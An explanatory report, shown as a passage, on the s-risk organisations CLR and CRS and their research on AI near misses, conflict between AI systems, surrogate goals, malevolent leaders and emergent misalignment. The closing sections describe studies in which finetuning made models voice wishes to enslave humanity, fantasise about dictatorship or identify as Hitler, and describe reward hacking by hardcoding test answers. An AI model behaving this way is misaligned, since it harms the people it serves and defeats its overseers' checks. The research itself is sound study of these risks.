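By 2025 the other members of CLR's conceptual research team, Anthony DiGiovanni, Anni Leskelä and Nicolas Macé, had come to a view similar to Clifton's, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. This split does not show who was right. It could be a warning that the people whose job was to think about such questions lost confidence, but philosophical researchers may also be unusually willing to let an abstract argument overrule their practical judgment.

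Clifton took a part-time job leading animal welfare grantmaking at Polaris Ventures, a funder now called Macroscopic Ventures. EAF had moved away from animal welfare when it concentrated on s-risks. Clifton thought his overall moral views were more likely to support animal welfare work, though he wasn't confident that it avoided the same objection.

Two former CLR summer fellows succeeded him, Tristan Cook as managing director and Mia Taylor as interim research director. They accepted that long-term consequences are hard to predict and that efforts to prevent s-risks are especially fragile, partly because those outcomes are so unlikely, but they still wanted CLR to continue.

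In its *2025 Plans*, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) said that most of its research would consist of experiments on language models, which would build expertise and working relationships with AI companies and other safety researchers. CLR would also study "strategic readiness", meaning when and how an intervention reliably reduces s-risks. It hoped to be in a good position to act once it knew what to ask for.

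This plan is sensible if more research will reduce the uncertainty. Clifton's argument still applies, though, because gaining influence over AI companies itself has unpredictable long-term effects.

Taylor had said at the outset that she would spend four months exploring other options before committing to CLR. She left in August 2025. Cook stayed on as managing director, and Niels Warncke took over the empirical research, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025).

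### Where the organisations stand in 2026

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) ceased operations in 2025, and its website now carries a request to support CLR instead.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, led by Cook, lists nine staff members, including him, and four research affiliates on its *Team* page. DiGiovanni stayed despite his doubts in 2025 and leads the research on how AI systems could bargain without catastrophic conflict. Clifton and Taylor are trustees, so a former director who doubts the strategy now helps oversee it.

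CLR cut back its community building in 2025 because many of the people responsible for it had left. It now has a research community manager again, Santeri Tani. It had eight summer fellows in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, when it kept the group small so that each fellow would get good mentoring. CLR also planned to hire one to three empirical researchers in 2026 and one more researcher for its work on strategic readiness.

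CRS has grown from a smaller base. It ran its first introductory fellowship on s-risks in 2024 and opened applications for a second in late 2025. Around that time its staff grew from three people to seven. Together they made up only about five full-time equivalents, and one of the founders said he did not need a regular salary (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2025).

Three of the four newcomers appear on the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Team* page in 2026. Alistair Stewart raises funds and looks after partnerships, Zoé Roy-Stang works on operations and the fellowship, and David Veldran, a doctoral student in philosophy, writes short posts for a general audience. Knutsson also works there part-time. In 2026 Vinding published *Compassionate Purpose*, a book that combines ethics with advice on the personal challenges of trying to reduce suffering.

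The two organisations overlap more now than they did in 2020, since both run introductory programmes and want to bring new people into the field. In 2024, CRS decided to focus more on practical themes, accessible writing and community building. This has been useful for the field because CLR was losing community builders at the time.

### What they count as their own mistakes

EAF and CLR have repeatedly criticised their own management. One recurring problem is that they did not write up their research. In 2018 EAF regretted putting too little effort into consolidating internal work and publishing a research agenda, which would have helped people inside and outside the organisation to coordinate. It published the agenda at the end of 2019. But CLR admitted in its appeal for 2023 that it had not shared a significant majority of the past year's conflict research with its intended audience. A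 year later Clifton wrote that CLR had accumulated "a lot of research debt".

CLR withheld some of this work intentionally, because it thinks that certain ideas about s-risks are risky to spread. Clifton's remark was about other internal results, which he wanted to turn into documents that others could use. CLR hopes to influence AI companies, and it can hardly do so with drafts it doesn't share.

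EAF said in 2018 that it had reacted too slowly to a shortage of operations staff and had put too much pressure on its existing staff. In 2021 CLR added two policies in response to an incident involving a staff member, and people within the organisation disagreed about how well the board had handled one incident. CLR planned a systematic review of its policies for 2022 but did not carry it out, again because it had too few operations staff.

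CLR also lacked a good way to check the quality of its research. It had planned to introduce systematic evaluation in 2021, especially by outsiders, but did not. It said its unusual priorities made this difficult anyway. A year later it was relying on journals, conferences and external researchers' comments on its drafts. These checks can catch errors in a paper but do not show whether its topic was worth choosing.

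EAF also admitted in 2018 that it had changed strategy too slowly after realising that its fundraising no longer matched its priorities, so staff had spent time on the wrong things. Promising talks with major philanthropists had mostly been unsuccessful. In hindsight, EAF would have agreed on a clear plan with regular check-ins, and talked less about effective altruism and more about the donors' own problems. It also admitted neglecting diversity and professional development, and appointed an officer for equal opportunity and organisational health.

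CLR's annual reviews have since become much shorter. The 2025 review mentions the departures and the reduced community building but has no list of mistakes.

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) has been less forthcoming. Its *Transparency* page has financial reports for 2021 to 2024 and an anonymous feedback form, but no account of what went wrong. Its reviews of 2024 and 2025 list achievements and plans, and comparing them shows that some plans were delayed. At the end of 2024, CRS intended to release a video course on s-risks in early 2025, publish Vinding's book that year and run two fellowships, one on suffering-focused ethics. A year later, the book was still in its final edit, applications had only recently opened for the next s-risk fellowship, and *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) listed video as something to explore in 2026. CRS did not explain these delays to its donors in that appeal,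 though such delays are common in an organisation with three people.

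## Research on failed alignment and conflict between AI systems

Most technical research on s-risks is about how advanced AI could cause astronomical suffering and how its designers could prevent it. The Foundational Research Institute first studied failures of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. By 2019 its researchers were working mainly on conflicts between AI systems, which could break out even if every system did exactly what its makers intended.

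### Suffering as a by-product

In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) set out a plan for this work, based on a central idea from Tomasik. Gloor thought it would be easier to avoid the worst outcomes than to get a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to bring about a utopia. Since others were already aiming for the best outcome, he wanted some researchers to identify the failures that would cause the most suffering and try to prevent them.

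An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, the field's stock example of a pointless goal, illustrates an incidental s-risk. It would spread through space to get more matter and energy for paperclips, and for that it would need robots, factories and computers. Some of the programs that run them might be able to suffer. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, discuss such programs as "suffering subroutines". Their evidence is that something like pain guides behaviour in a wide variety of animals, so an indifferent AI might find it the most efficient way to guide the behaviour of its programs.

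These workers might not feel much happiness either. Sotala and Gloor draw on a hypothesis from psychology that negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as fleeing from danger, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. An AI that runs a command economy would need workers that react correctly to trouble, but it may have little use for workers that form friendships. The workers could then feel fear and pain but hardly any joy. This is very speculative, since the hypothesis is about human emotions and nobody knows whether worker programs would feel anything. Sotala and Gloor add that suffering subroutines may be less common if suffering requires something specific, such as a particular kind of self-model.

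Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for an AI's mistreatment of conscious minds that it simulates. An AI could simulate people to study them, or simulate the evolution of life on Earth many times to estimate how common alien civilisations are. If the evolutionary simulations were detailed enough, the animals in them would suffer as wild animals do now.

The number of such computations an AI runs depends on what else it could do with the resources. Gloor, who credits Shulman with the idea, compares the paperclip maximiser with an AI that only wants to protect a single paperclip. Every simulation the maximiser runs uses resources it could have turned into paperclips. The protector has no competing use for a galaxy's resources, so it would use them for more research and defences, in case they make its paperclip slightly safer. Gloor therefore thought that easily satisfied goals could lead to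 more suffering, although one might expect an AI with modest goals to be safer.

This made him especially concerned about reinforcement learning, a method that trains systems with rewards. A system trained this way might seize control of its own reward signal and then use the rest of the universe to guard it. He conceded that an AI with modest goals might be easier to compromise with.

Even an AI that values happiness could accept a lot of suffering in pursuit of it. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate by Bostrom that every second of delay in colonising space loses 10^14 potential lives. At that rate, spending a year designing robots that cannot suffer would lose about 3 × 10^21 lives (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds). An AI that took the figure literally might send robots that suffer rather than wait. Gloor thought that an AI willing to compromise with people who prioritise reducing suffering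 could avoid most of this suffering, for example while giving up at most 15 percent of the happy minds it would otherwise create.

### Why partial success could be worse than failure

A near miss is an AI that is almost aligned with human values but whose remaining error causes great suffering. A paperclip maximiser would have no reason to create minds for their own sake, but an AI that has learned most of what humans value might fill the universe with them. If it has misunderstood one important part of a good life, all of those minds could be miserable. In Gloor's version, programmers describe a kind of being and the conditions meant to be good for it, but a bug or loophole makes the conditions bad.

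The error could also be in the values the AI learns. Sotala and Gloor give an example from Victorian London, where opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth worried more about the "lascivious" dreams it might cause than about the mother's pain. An AI that learns human values partly from the past might give too much weight to ideas like these. Yudkowsky's flipped sign is the extreme case of a near miss.

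So alignment research could increase suffering if it turns total failures into near misses. Suppose an AI with alien goals causes 1 unit of suffering, a near miss causes 100 and an aligned AI causes none. The table shows what extra research might do at two stages of the field.

| Stage of the field | Alien goals | Near miss | Aligned | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, without the extra research | 60% | 10% | 30% | 10.6 |
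| Early, with it | 40% | 20% | 40% | 20.4 |
| Mature, without the extra research | 10% | 40% | 50% | 40.1 |
| Mature, with it | 10% | 20% | 70% | 20.1 |

The research makes an aligned AI more likely in both stages. In the early stage it also doubles the chance of a near miss, which nearly doubles expected suffering. In the mature stage it turns near misses into successes, which halves expected suffering.

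The real world may be closer to the mature stage. AI companies want products that understand people, so they would teach their systems human concepts, including suffering, even if no altruist had ever worked on alignment. If this alone makes completely alien goals unlikely, better alignment mostly prevents near misses. However, an AI can understand a human concept without having goals that involve it, so this argument is not conclusive.

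The assumption that near misses are a hundred times worse is also disputable. An AI with slightly wrong values might still share the nearly universal human horror of torture and create minds that are only mildly unhappy. An AI with alien goals would have no such aversion to making its subroutines suffer. If both kinds of failure cause 1 unit of suffering, the extra research reduces expected suffering even in the early stage, from 0.7 to 0.6.

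Some approaches to alignment also largely avoid the problem. An AI that carries out a limited task under human supervision does not need a complete description of human values, so its designers have fewer chances to get such a description slightly wrong.

Sotala and Gloor list general alignment research first among their recommendations. Most people do not want astronomical suffering, so an aligned superintelligence would avoid causing it and could stop others from causing it. The Center on Long-Term Risk is more guarded, writing in its beginner's guide that solving alignment seems neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI.

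Gloor wrote in 2016 that his institute had spent too long on whether AI safety as a whole was good for people who want to reduce suffering. He thought it more useful to divide the field into parts and support those that clearly help. This seems right, since AI companies would keep trying to align their systems whatever a small institute concluded.

### Fail-safe designs

Gloor called his proposals "fail-safe" measures because they would limit the suffering if humans lost control of an AI. In the subtitle of an early copy of the report, he wrote that they "might be our top intervention", while the copy on CLR's website uses the more modest phrase "in favor of".

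One proposal is to reorder safety research so that it starts with the problems that lead to the worst near misses. Researchers could ask, for example, whether it is more dangerous to specify an AI's goal explicitly or to let the AI work out indirectly what people want. They could also focus on the approach to building AI that would fail most badly. For reinforcement learning, Gloor suggested ways to interrupt a system safely. Someone who only wants to rule out the worst outcomes can work on approaches that other safety researchers have rejected as too hard to control, because a little control may be enough.

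Gloor also proposed giving an AI a simpler backup goal that takes over if its main goal fails a safety test. In early experiments, researchers could use dummy goals that are easy to program and interesting enough to measure progress. These goals would do comparatively little damage if the system unexpectedly became very powerful. He warned that none of this work should speed up AI development.

Backup goals are hard to get right because people with different values have to agree on the safety test, and the backup has to take over at the right moment. Gloor wanted the backup to be "less ambitious" than the main goal, but by his own argument about the paperclip protector, an AI with an unambitious goal may have more resources to spare for computations that involve suffering.

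Sotala and Gloor also found that if an AI's backup goal is to reduce suffering and there are several superintelligences, the others could create suffering to force it to do what they want. They add that Yudkowsky's proposal to build AI without a complete description of human values would protect against this extortion as well as against a flipped sign in the AI's goal.

In his sketches, Gloor assumes that programmers write an AI's goals. Developers of today's language models instead shape behaviour through training, and cannot simply look up a model's goal and add a second one. Backup goals are therefore hard to apply to these models, but researchers can still ask which of the models' possible failures would be worst.

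### Why the institute turned to conflict

The problem with backup goals had already raised the possibility of conflict between AI systems, and Sotala and Gloor recommended studying extortion through economics, game theory and decision theory. In December 2019, the institute began publishing Clifton's research agenda on the subject, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

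In the preface, the Center on Long-Term Risk says it considers s-risks from conflict among the most important, tractable and neglected. It thinks that threats against altruistic values "may be among the largest sources of expected suffering", because a threatener chooses the harm that the other side most wants to avoid. The most effective threat against an AI that cares about suffering may be to create suffering. An indifferent AI causes suffering only as far as it is useful for some other task, whereas a threatener has a reason to make it as bad as possible.

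The subject also had practical advantages. The Center on Long-Term Risk argued that designers could make AI systems more cooperative and that this would benefit everyone who wants to shape the long-run future. AI researchers can be interested in cooperation even if they have never thought about s-risks. The work also remains useful if alignment succeeds, because two AI systems that correctly carry out the goals of two hostile governments can still fight each other.

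In the comments on the preface, a reader asked whether focusing on s-risks leads to different technical goals. The agenda's author replied that it changes which problems one works on first, and that he had deliberately chosen topics that are also valuable to people who do not focus on s-risks.

In the same discussion, the editor of the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, agreed that carried-out threats were the most plausible route to s-risks, because an indifferent AI would rarely find it useful for humans to suffer rather than not exist. But the editor expected other technical safety research to do more good unless one believes that s-risks far outweigh extinction risks, because an AI that doesn't care about humans seemed both more likely and easier to prevent by technical means.

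Another reader objected that a civilisation spread across galaxies could cause more suffering than has occurred in all of Earth's history by spending 0.01 percent of its resources on simulations or video games with suffering characters. The editor clarified that the comment was about the biggest s-risks, those with "widespread optimization for suffering". Conflict may therefore be the most likely source of the worst outcomes but not of s-risks in general.

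### How capable agents can end up fighting

Fighting is wasteful, so it is not obvious why very capable agents would do it. Suppose two AI systems both want a territory worth 10 units. The first would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose resources worth 3 units by fighting. The expected gain from war is then 3 units for the first (0.6 × 10 − 3) and 1 unit for the second (0.4 × 10 − 3). If both trusted a computer simulation of the war and gave the territory to the simulated winner, their expected gains would be 6 and 4 units. The agenda discusses this kind of peaceful settlement and draws on political science research about why states fail to reach one.

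Private information is a common obstacle to agreement. Suppose the prize is again 10 units, and a fight would use up 2 units of each side's resources. The first AI is either strong, with an 80 percent chance of winning, or weak, with a 40 percent chance. Only the first AI knows which it is. The second AI thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the first is weak, and it can make one offer.

A strong AI can expect 6 units from fighting (0.8 × 10 − 2), and a weak one can expect 2 (0.4 × 10 − 2). If the second AI offers 6, either type accepts and the second AI keeps 4. If it offers 2, a weak AI accepts and the second AI keeps 8, but a strong AI fights and the second AI gets nothing on average (0.2 × 10 − 2). Since the first AI has a 60 percent chance of being weak, the low offer is worth 4.8 on average (0.6 × 8), which is more than the 4 from the high offer. So the second AI makes the low offer,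 and the two fight with a probability of 40 percent although neither has made a mistake. A strong AI cannot prevent this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak one would say the same.

AI systems might be able to prove such claims by letting others inspect their code. In the example, the second AI would then offer each type exactly what it could expect from a fight, and there would be no war. But inspection might also reveal weaknesses that an opponent could exploit, so an AI may have good reasons to refuse.

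Settlements can also fail because one side cannot credibly commit to keeping them. A state that expects its rival to grow stronger may prefer to fight now, since the rival cannot credibly promise not to demand more later. An AI that can modify itself, or show others how it will decide, may be able to make commitments that no government could. That would make contracts easier but also make threats more credible.

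The agenda leaves open whether concentrating power would be safer, because there is no simple answer in the international relations literature about which distributions of power are most peaceful. A single AI that dominated the world would have no rival to fight, but attempts to concentrate power could start an arms race.

### Commitment races

An invented game shows how the ability to make commitments can itself cause a disaster. One AI, the demander, can commit to harming another, the target, unless the target hands over 4 units of resources. The harm would be as bad for the target as losing 40 units, and the demander would lose 1 unit by inflicting it.

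| What happens | Demander | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| The demander makes a threat and the target pays | +4 | −4 |
| The target refuses and the demander carries out the threat | −1 | −40 |

If the demander commits first, the target does best by paying. If the target commits to refusing first, and the demander knows it, the demander does best by making no threat. So each side gains by committing before the other. But if both commit before either knows what the other has done, the result is the last row, the worst outcome for both.

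*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) described this danger for "consequentialists", agents that judge their options only by the consequences. Such an agent doesn't consider whether someone maliciously created the bad choice it faces. It would give in to a threat whenever giving in had better consequences than refusing, which makes it an attractive target. It therefore has a strong reason to commit early to not giving in, but an agent that commits early has had less time to think and knows less about the others.

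Greater intelligence may not solve the problem. An AI might get caught in the race to make commitments before it can redesign how it makes decisions, or its developers might lock it into a bad commitment. AI systems that can observe each other are less likely to make incompatible commitments by accident, but transparency also makes committing more attractive, because a commitment only deters an opponent who can see it.

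The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) was optimistic. Its original solution relied on the claim that an AI can avoid being influenced by an opponent if it makes its own commitment before simulating the opponent. In April 2025 the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, and now thinks only that the method might stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. Two sides that both demanded nearly everything could still end up in conflict.

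### Surrogate goals

Baumann proposed making failed threats harmless by giving an agent a surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal meant to draw threats away from what the agent originally cares about. In the game, the target could adopt the goal that nobody arranges pebbles in a certain pattern on an uninhabited planet. The target would respond to a threat to make the pattern exactly as it would to a threat of the real harm, so the demander would have just as much leverage.

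Suppose the demander also loses 1 unit by making the pattern. The target now acts as if the pattern were as bad as losing 40 units, but it loses nothing it originally cared about.

| What happens | Demander, with or without the surrogate goal | Target without it | Target with it: the value it acts on | Target with it: the loss by its original goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
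| The target pays | +4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| The demander carries out the threat | −1 | −40 | −40 | 0 |

The surrogate goal doesn't change either side's bargaining position. The target still pays if it thinks the demander is more than 10 percent likely to carry out the threat, because 10 percent of 40 is 4. The demander still gains from making a threat if the target is more than 20 percent likely to pay (0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0).

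Suppose that out of 100 encounters, 70 involve no threat, 20 end with the target paying 4 units, and 10 end with the demander carrying out a threat, in which case the demander loses 1 unit and the target loses 40. The demander gains 70 units in total (20 × 4 − 10 × 1), with or without the surrogate goal. Without it, the target loses 480 units (20 × 4 + 10 × 40). With it, the target loses only the 80 units it pays. If the carried-out threats would otherwise have made digital minds suffer, the surrogate goal prevents that suffering. The target still pays as often as before, because a surrogate goal makes carried-out threats harmless but doesn't make extortion unprofitable.

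For this to work, several conditions have to hold:

- The target must take threats against the surrogate goal just as seriously. Suppose it pays in half of the cases when the harm is real but only in 30 percent when the threat involves pebbles. The demander can then expect 1.5 units from a real threat (0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1) and only 0.5 from a threat with pebbles (0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1), so it will choose the real one.
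- The demander must be able to verify this. If it suspects a trick, it will threaten the real harm to be safe.
- Threats against the surrogate goal must not cost the demander more than real ones, and they should not be much cheaper either. If making the pattern cost only 0.1 units, a threat would pay off whenever the target was more than about 2.4 percent likely to give in (0.1 ÷ 4.1), and the demander might make many more threats.
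- The pattern must be harmless to everyone else, and the target must not waste resources searching the universe for pebbles.
- The demander must want the payment and not the harm itself. A malicious agent has no reason to accept a harmless substitute.
- The target must adopt the surrogate goal before the demander commits to the real harm, and must keep it when it modifies itself or builds a successor.

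The first condition is the most awkward because, once the demander has switched to threats about pebbles, the target can refuse the demand without any loss to its original goals. If the target always refuses, a demander that foresees this will go back to threatening the real harm. The target is therefore better off if it cannot treat the surrogate goal as a pretence.

### Safe Pareto improvements and what AI companies could do

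A surrogate goal can be a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, however the original bargaining would have gone. The computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer formalized the idea for people who let representatives play a game on their behalf. The surrogate goal in the last table fits the definition, since in every row the demander gets the same and the target gets the same or more by its original goals.

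Parties can use a safe Pareto improvement without agreeing on a fair result or predicting how the bargaining will end. A mediator who proposed that the target always pay 2 units would need both sides' consent, and a target that expected to face no threat would refuse. The surrogate goal changes only what happens if the bargaining fails, and leaves open who gets what. The simulated war similarly keeps each side's chance of winning but removes the damage from fighting.

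In its review of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk reports that it better understands when and why capable AI systems would not use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) by default, even though an SPI leaves everyone at least as well off. This work builds on a post from 2024. The Center has also studied when attempts to promote SPIs might undermine them.

The review does not describe these cases, but the conditions above suggest some. An AI might commit to a way of bargaining before it has considered SPIs, or it might be unable to prove that its surrogate goal is real. Its developers might also train unusual goals out of it because they look like faults. An attempt could backfire if a company trained an AI to profess a surrogate goal that had no effect on its decisions. Others who noticed might then stop believing any AI that claimed to have one, even if the claim was true.

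In 2025 CLR also began drafting policies to propose to AI companies, to make it more likely that transformative AI uses SPIs. It planned to turn the drafts into concrete, practical requests in 2026, with advice from other s-risk researchers and contacts at the companies. It might combine them with other measures, such as getting AI systems to think about "open-minded" decision theory, which concerns how an agent should act when it becomes aware of possibilities it had overlooked. An AI that reasons this way might be less likely to get stuck with a rash commitment.

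CLR thinks SPIs could also be used in acausal trade, a hypothetical kind of cooperation between agents that cannot communicate but can reason about what the other would do. In 2025 it wrote up earlier internal work on how an AI's overseers could prevent serious mistakes in such trades, including a post on ways overseers might want the AI to be "wiser".

Companies could consider the SPI proposals without accepting CLR's moral views, since any developer has reason to want its AI to avoid damaging conflicts. But CLR has not yet determined when the proposals would be safe to implement, and its 2026 work on strategic readiness includes research on how they could backfire.

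## Research on malicious leaders and malicious AI personas

One reason s-risk researchers worry more about malice than indifference is that surrogate goals don't work against someone who wants the harm itself. Another is that a malicious agent looks for ways to cause more suffering, while an indifferent one would accept a painless method that works equally well.

Suppose an indifferent AI and a malicious AI have the same computing power. The indifferent AI uses 0.1 percent of it on programs that suffer mildly, with an intensity of 1. The malicious AI uses 1 percent on programs designed to suffer as much as possible, with an intensity of 1,000. The malicious AI then causes 10,000 times as much suffering (0.01 × 1,000 compared with 0.001 × 1). With these invented numbers, indifferent AI accounts for more expected suffering only if it is more than 10,000 times as likely as malicious AI. The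 comparison therefore depends heavily on how often malicious agents gain great power.

### How malevolent people gain power

Althaus and Baumann (2020) looked at human rulers in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. They define malevolent people as those who score very highly on at least some of the four traits psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellianism means manipulating others for one's own gain without regard for morality. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance and a constant need for admiration. Psychopathy combines callousness and impulsiveness with a lack of empathy and guilt. Sadism is pleasure in other people's pain.

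These traits tend to occur together and vary in degree. Many people flatter their superiors or enjoy a political opponent's mishap. Althaus and Baumann are concerned with the few who would enjoy watching torture or kill a former friend to consolidate their power. They give Hitler, Stalin and Mao as examples.

Such people may be overrepresented among leaders because Machiavellians and narcissists are often obsessed with power or fame. Political instability also gives them an advantage, since anyone reluctant to murder or betray rivals is likely to lose. Other people often fail to recognise them. US President Truman, for instance, had the impression that Stalin would stand by his agreements.

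It is harder to show that the leaders' personalities caused the atrocities. Historians may look more closely for signs of malice in a leader who killed millions than in one who did some good. Power can also corrupt people who were not especially malevolent to begin with. Althaus and Baumann reply that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did much less harm. This comparison is some evidence that personality mattered, but both leaders also ruled later and under different circumstances.

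Advanced AI could make a malevolent ruler's power permanent. Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin with an AI that does what he wants and a way to upload his mind to a computer. He would never die, and nobody would be left to restrain him. Malevolent people could also make other AI disasters more likely. They tend to take more risks, so they might ignore warning signs while developing a dangerous system. They are probably also more willing to make threats, and AI systems could inherit that willingness.

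### Screening and its problems

Althaus and Baumann's main proposal is to develop tests of malevolence that are hard to cheat, and to use them on candidates for very powerful positions. Current tests mostly rely on interviews and questionnaires, so an intelligent person can lie. Former colleagues could rate the candidate instead, but the candidate may have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans might reveal whether someone feels pleasure at seeing others in pain, though this would require considerable scientific progress.

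Existing research on psychopaths may also focus on the wrong people, because psychologists mostly study psychopaths who were caught. A common checklist for psychopathy has two parts, one for cruelty, manipulation and lack of guilt, and another for impulsiveness and poor planning. Someone who scores highly only on the first part is probably more dangerous than someone who scores highly on both, because self-control helps a person stay out of prison and reach powerful positions.

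A hypothetical example shows how much a test's accuracy matters. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates are dangerously malevolent, and a test identifies 80 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It flags 80 malevolent people and 495 others, so 86 percent of those flagged are not dangerous. If the malevolent candidates are good at faking and the test catches only 20 percent of them, that share rises to 96 percent. The 80 dangerous people it misses can also point to a good test result.

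Governments could also misuse such tests by branding their opponents as psychopaths. And it may be unfair to exclude people because of traits they cannot change and may never have acted on. Althaus and Baumann raise both objections, but they compare screening to top-secret security clearances, for which officials already interview former spouses and read psychiatric records. This comparison answers part of the fairness objection for a few powerful jobs. But governments could still falsify the results, especially where honest screening is most needed.

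Their other proposals range from the conventional to the very controversial. Democracy and less polarised politics would probably make it harder for malevolent people to gain power, although many people already work on both. AI developers could screen the people whose feedback shapes a powerful system. If scientists learn to emulate human brains, they could screen the first people they emulate.

Althaus and Baumann's most controversial idea is that if parents begin to select embryos for intelligence, it would be important to select against extreme malevolence too, because very intelligent sadists would be especially dangerous. They do not advocate genetic enhancement itself, and they call public campaigning for such selection premature. A totalitarian state might use the same methods to breed out rebelliousness.

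The topic has attracted some interest outside the s-risk organisations. In *Risks from malevolent actors*, 80,000 Hours classes it as "sometimes recommended", meaning it could be among the best things to work on but offers fewer good opportunities than the nonprofit's top problems.

### From sadists to fanatics

In 2020 Althaus and Baumann conceded that dangerous ideologies have plausibly done much more harm than the personalities of individual leaders. They focused on personality anyway, partly because tens of millions of people already oppose such ideologies or work for political stability.

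Althaus later gave ideology more weight, describing fanatics in *David Althaus's Shortform* as perhaps even more worrisome than sadists because they may believe it is morally good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers. In some ideologies, a wrongdoer is anyone who doesn't share the faith. Fanatics can also recruit followers by openly calling for punishment, while sadists may have to hide what they enjoy.

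The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. By its count, fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and fanatical actors were responsible for 69 percent of deaths from mass violence in that period.

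These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The definition of fanaticism includes a willingness to use violence, so finding that fanatics were responsible for mass violence is not surprising. The figures also depend on debatable choices, such as splitting the Second World War into three entries. And the ten largest atrocities account for 68 percent of the deaths in the 116 events with more than 100,000 victims, so classifying a few cases differently could change the figures considerably.

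The essay leaves out accidental famines because it is meant to show what powerful people want. It argues that technology gives people more control over what happens, citing the decline in deaths from infectious disease and starvation. Most of the remaining harm in a technologically mature civilisation might therefore be intentional.

A survey of 1,084 people provides more direct evidence about the desire to punish. Some respondents said that if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish evil people forever; that evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever; and that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves this. Between 11 and 14 percent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan gave all three answers, as did 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

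If the sample was spread evenly across these six countries, each figure rests on only about 180 people. Answering a question about hell is also very different from creating one, and many of these respondents would probably recoil if they had to watch the suffering. But the use of three questions makes it less likely that people simply answered carelessly. Even if only a few of them meant it, the survey suggests that a wish for endless suffering is not confined to clinical sadists.

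The essay recommends better information security and control over computing power to make it harder for fanatics to obtain powerful AI, as well as measures against AI-assisted coups. It also proposes training AI systems to be less fanatical.

### Insecure code and malicious answers

A language model can also behave maliciously without a malicious owner. Researchers call a consistent character in a model's behaviour a "persona". Companies train their models to express a helpful and harmless persona, but the models have also learned from their training text how villains talk. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies malicious personas because it considers them an alignment failure that is especially worrying for s-risks, and because it finds personas useful for reasoning about how training on one task affects behaviour on others.

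Jan Betley and colleagues, including Daniel Tan and Niels Warncke, who now work at CLR, reported the main finding in 2025. They finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, in which the model wrote code with security flaws. *Nature* published a version of the study in January 2026.

After finetuning, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, according to Nature Asia. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20 percent of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0 percent for the original model. This effect, called emergent misalignment, also appeared in other models, including one from the Chinese company Alibaba. Nature Asia adds that it remains unclear how the bad behaviour spreads from one task to another.

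Two comparisons suggest that the apparent intention behind the code matters. Models trained on similar examples with secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained to write insecure code in an educational context, where there is an innocent reason for the flaws.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict this result. The paper's experiments suggest that it occurs because misbehaving in general is a more stable and efficient solution than misbehaving only on the narrow task, although a model can learn to do either.

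### Cheating and bad taste

Mia Taylor, CLR's research director until August 2025, and colleagues found that the training examples need not be dangerous. They finetuned models on examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by defeating the purpose of a task. For example, a programmer asked to write a sorting program could make it recognise the test lists and return stored answers. The tasks in the study were harmless, such as writing poetry or simple code. The finetuned models nevertheless fantasised about establishing dictatorships and encouraged harmful actions, according to the forum post *emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*.

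*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) repeated this experiment with a later OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, and two smaller models, GPT-4.1-mini and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. All three became misaligned, though the effect was weaker in the smaller models. Insecure code had a stronger effect than reward hacking. A control set of very similar examples without the cheating did not cause misalignment.

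Finetuning can cause misalignment even when the training data contains no wrongdoing. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, which began as a project in CLR's summer fellowship, Anders Woodruff used short training examples in which an assistant expressed unpopular tastes. When asked about music, for instance, it said it liked out-of-tune recorder solos. Woodruff chose this material after noticing that models finetuned on lies, bad medical information or reward hacking tended to prefer unpopular art.

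GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9 percent of the time after training on unpopular preferences, and Qwen2.5-32B also became misaligned. Training on popular preferences, expressed in the same contexts and with the same force, had a much smaller effect. Woodruff also tried longer explanations and milder wording, but unpopular preferences still caused misalignment.

Readers of the post suggested other interpretations. The model might have learned to be provocative, like someone who names an embarrassing band to get a reaction. Or it might have learned to say unpopular things in general, some of which happen to be evil. One reader proposed testing this with questions where the popular answer is the less ethical one. Another suggested a deliberately silly dataset and later reported that it caused misalignment too. If so many kinds of odd data cause misalignment, a company could cause it by accident,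 but it is also less clear that the models have learned anything specifically about malice.

Owain Evans, who also co-wrote the original study, described a further experiment in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. His team trained a model on 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite soup or composer. The facts fitted Hitler, and the model began to identify as him. Qureshi notes that this training data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit.

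### How inoculation prompting works

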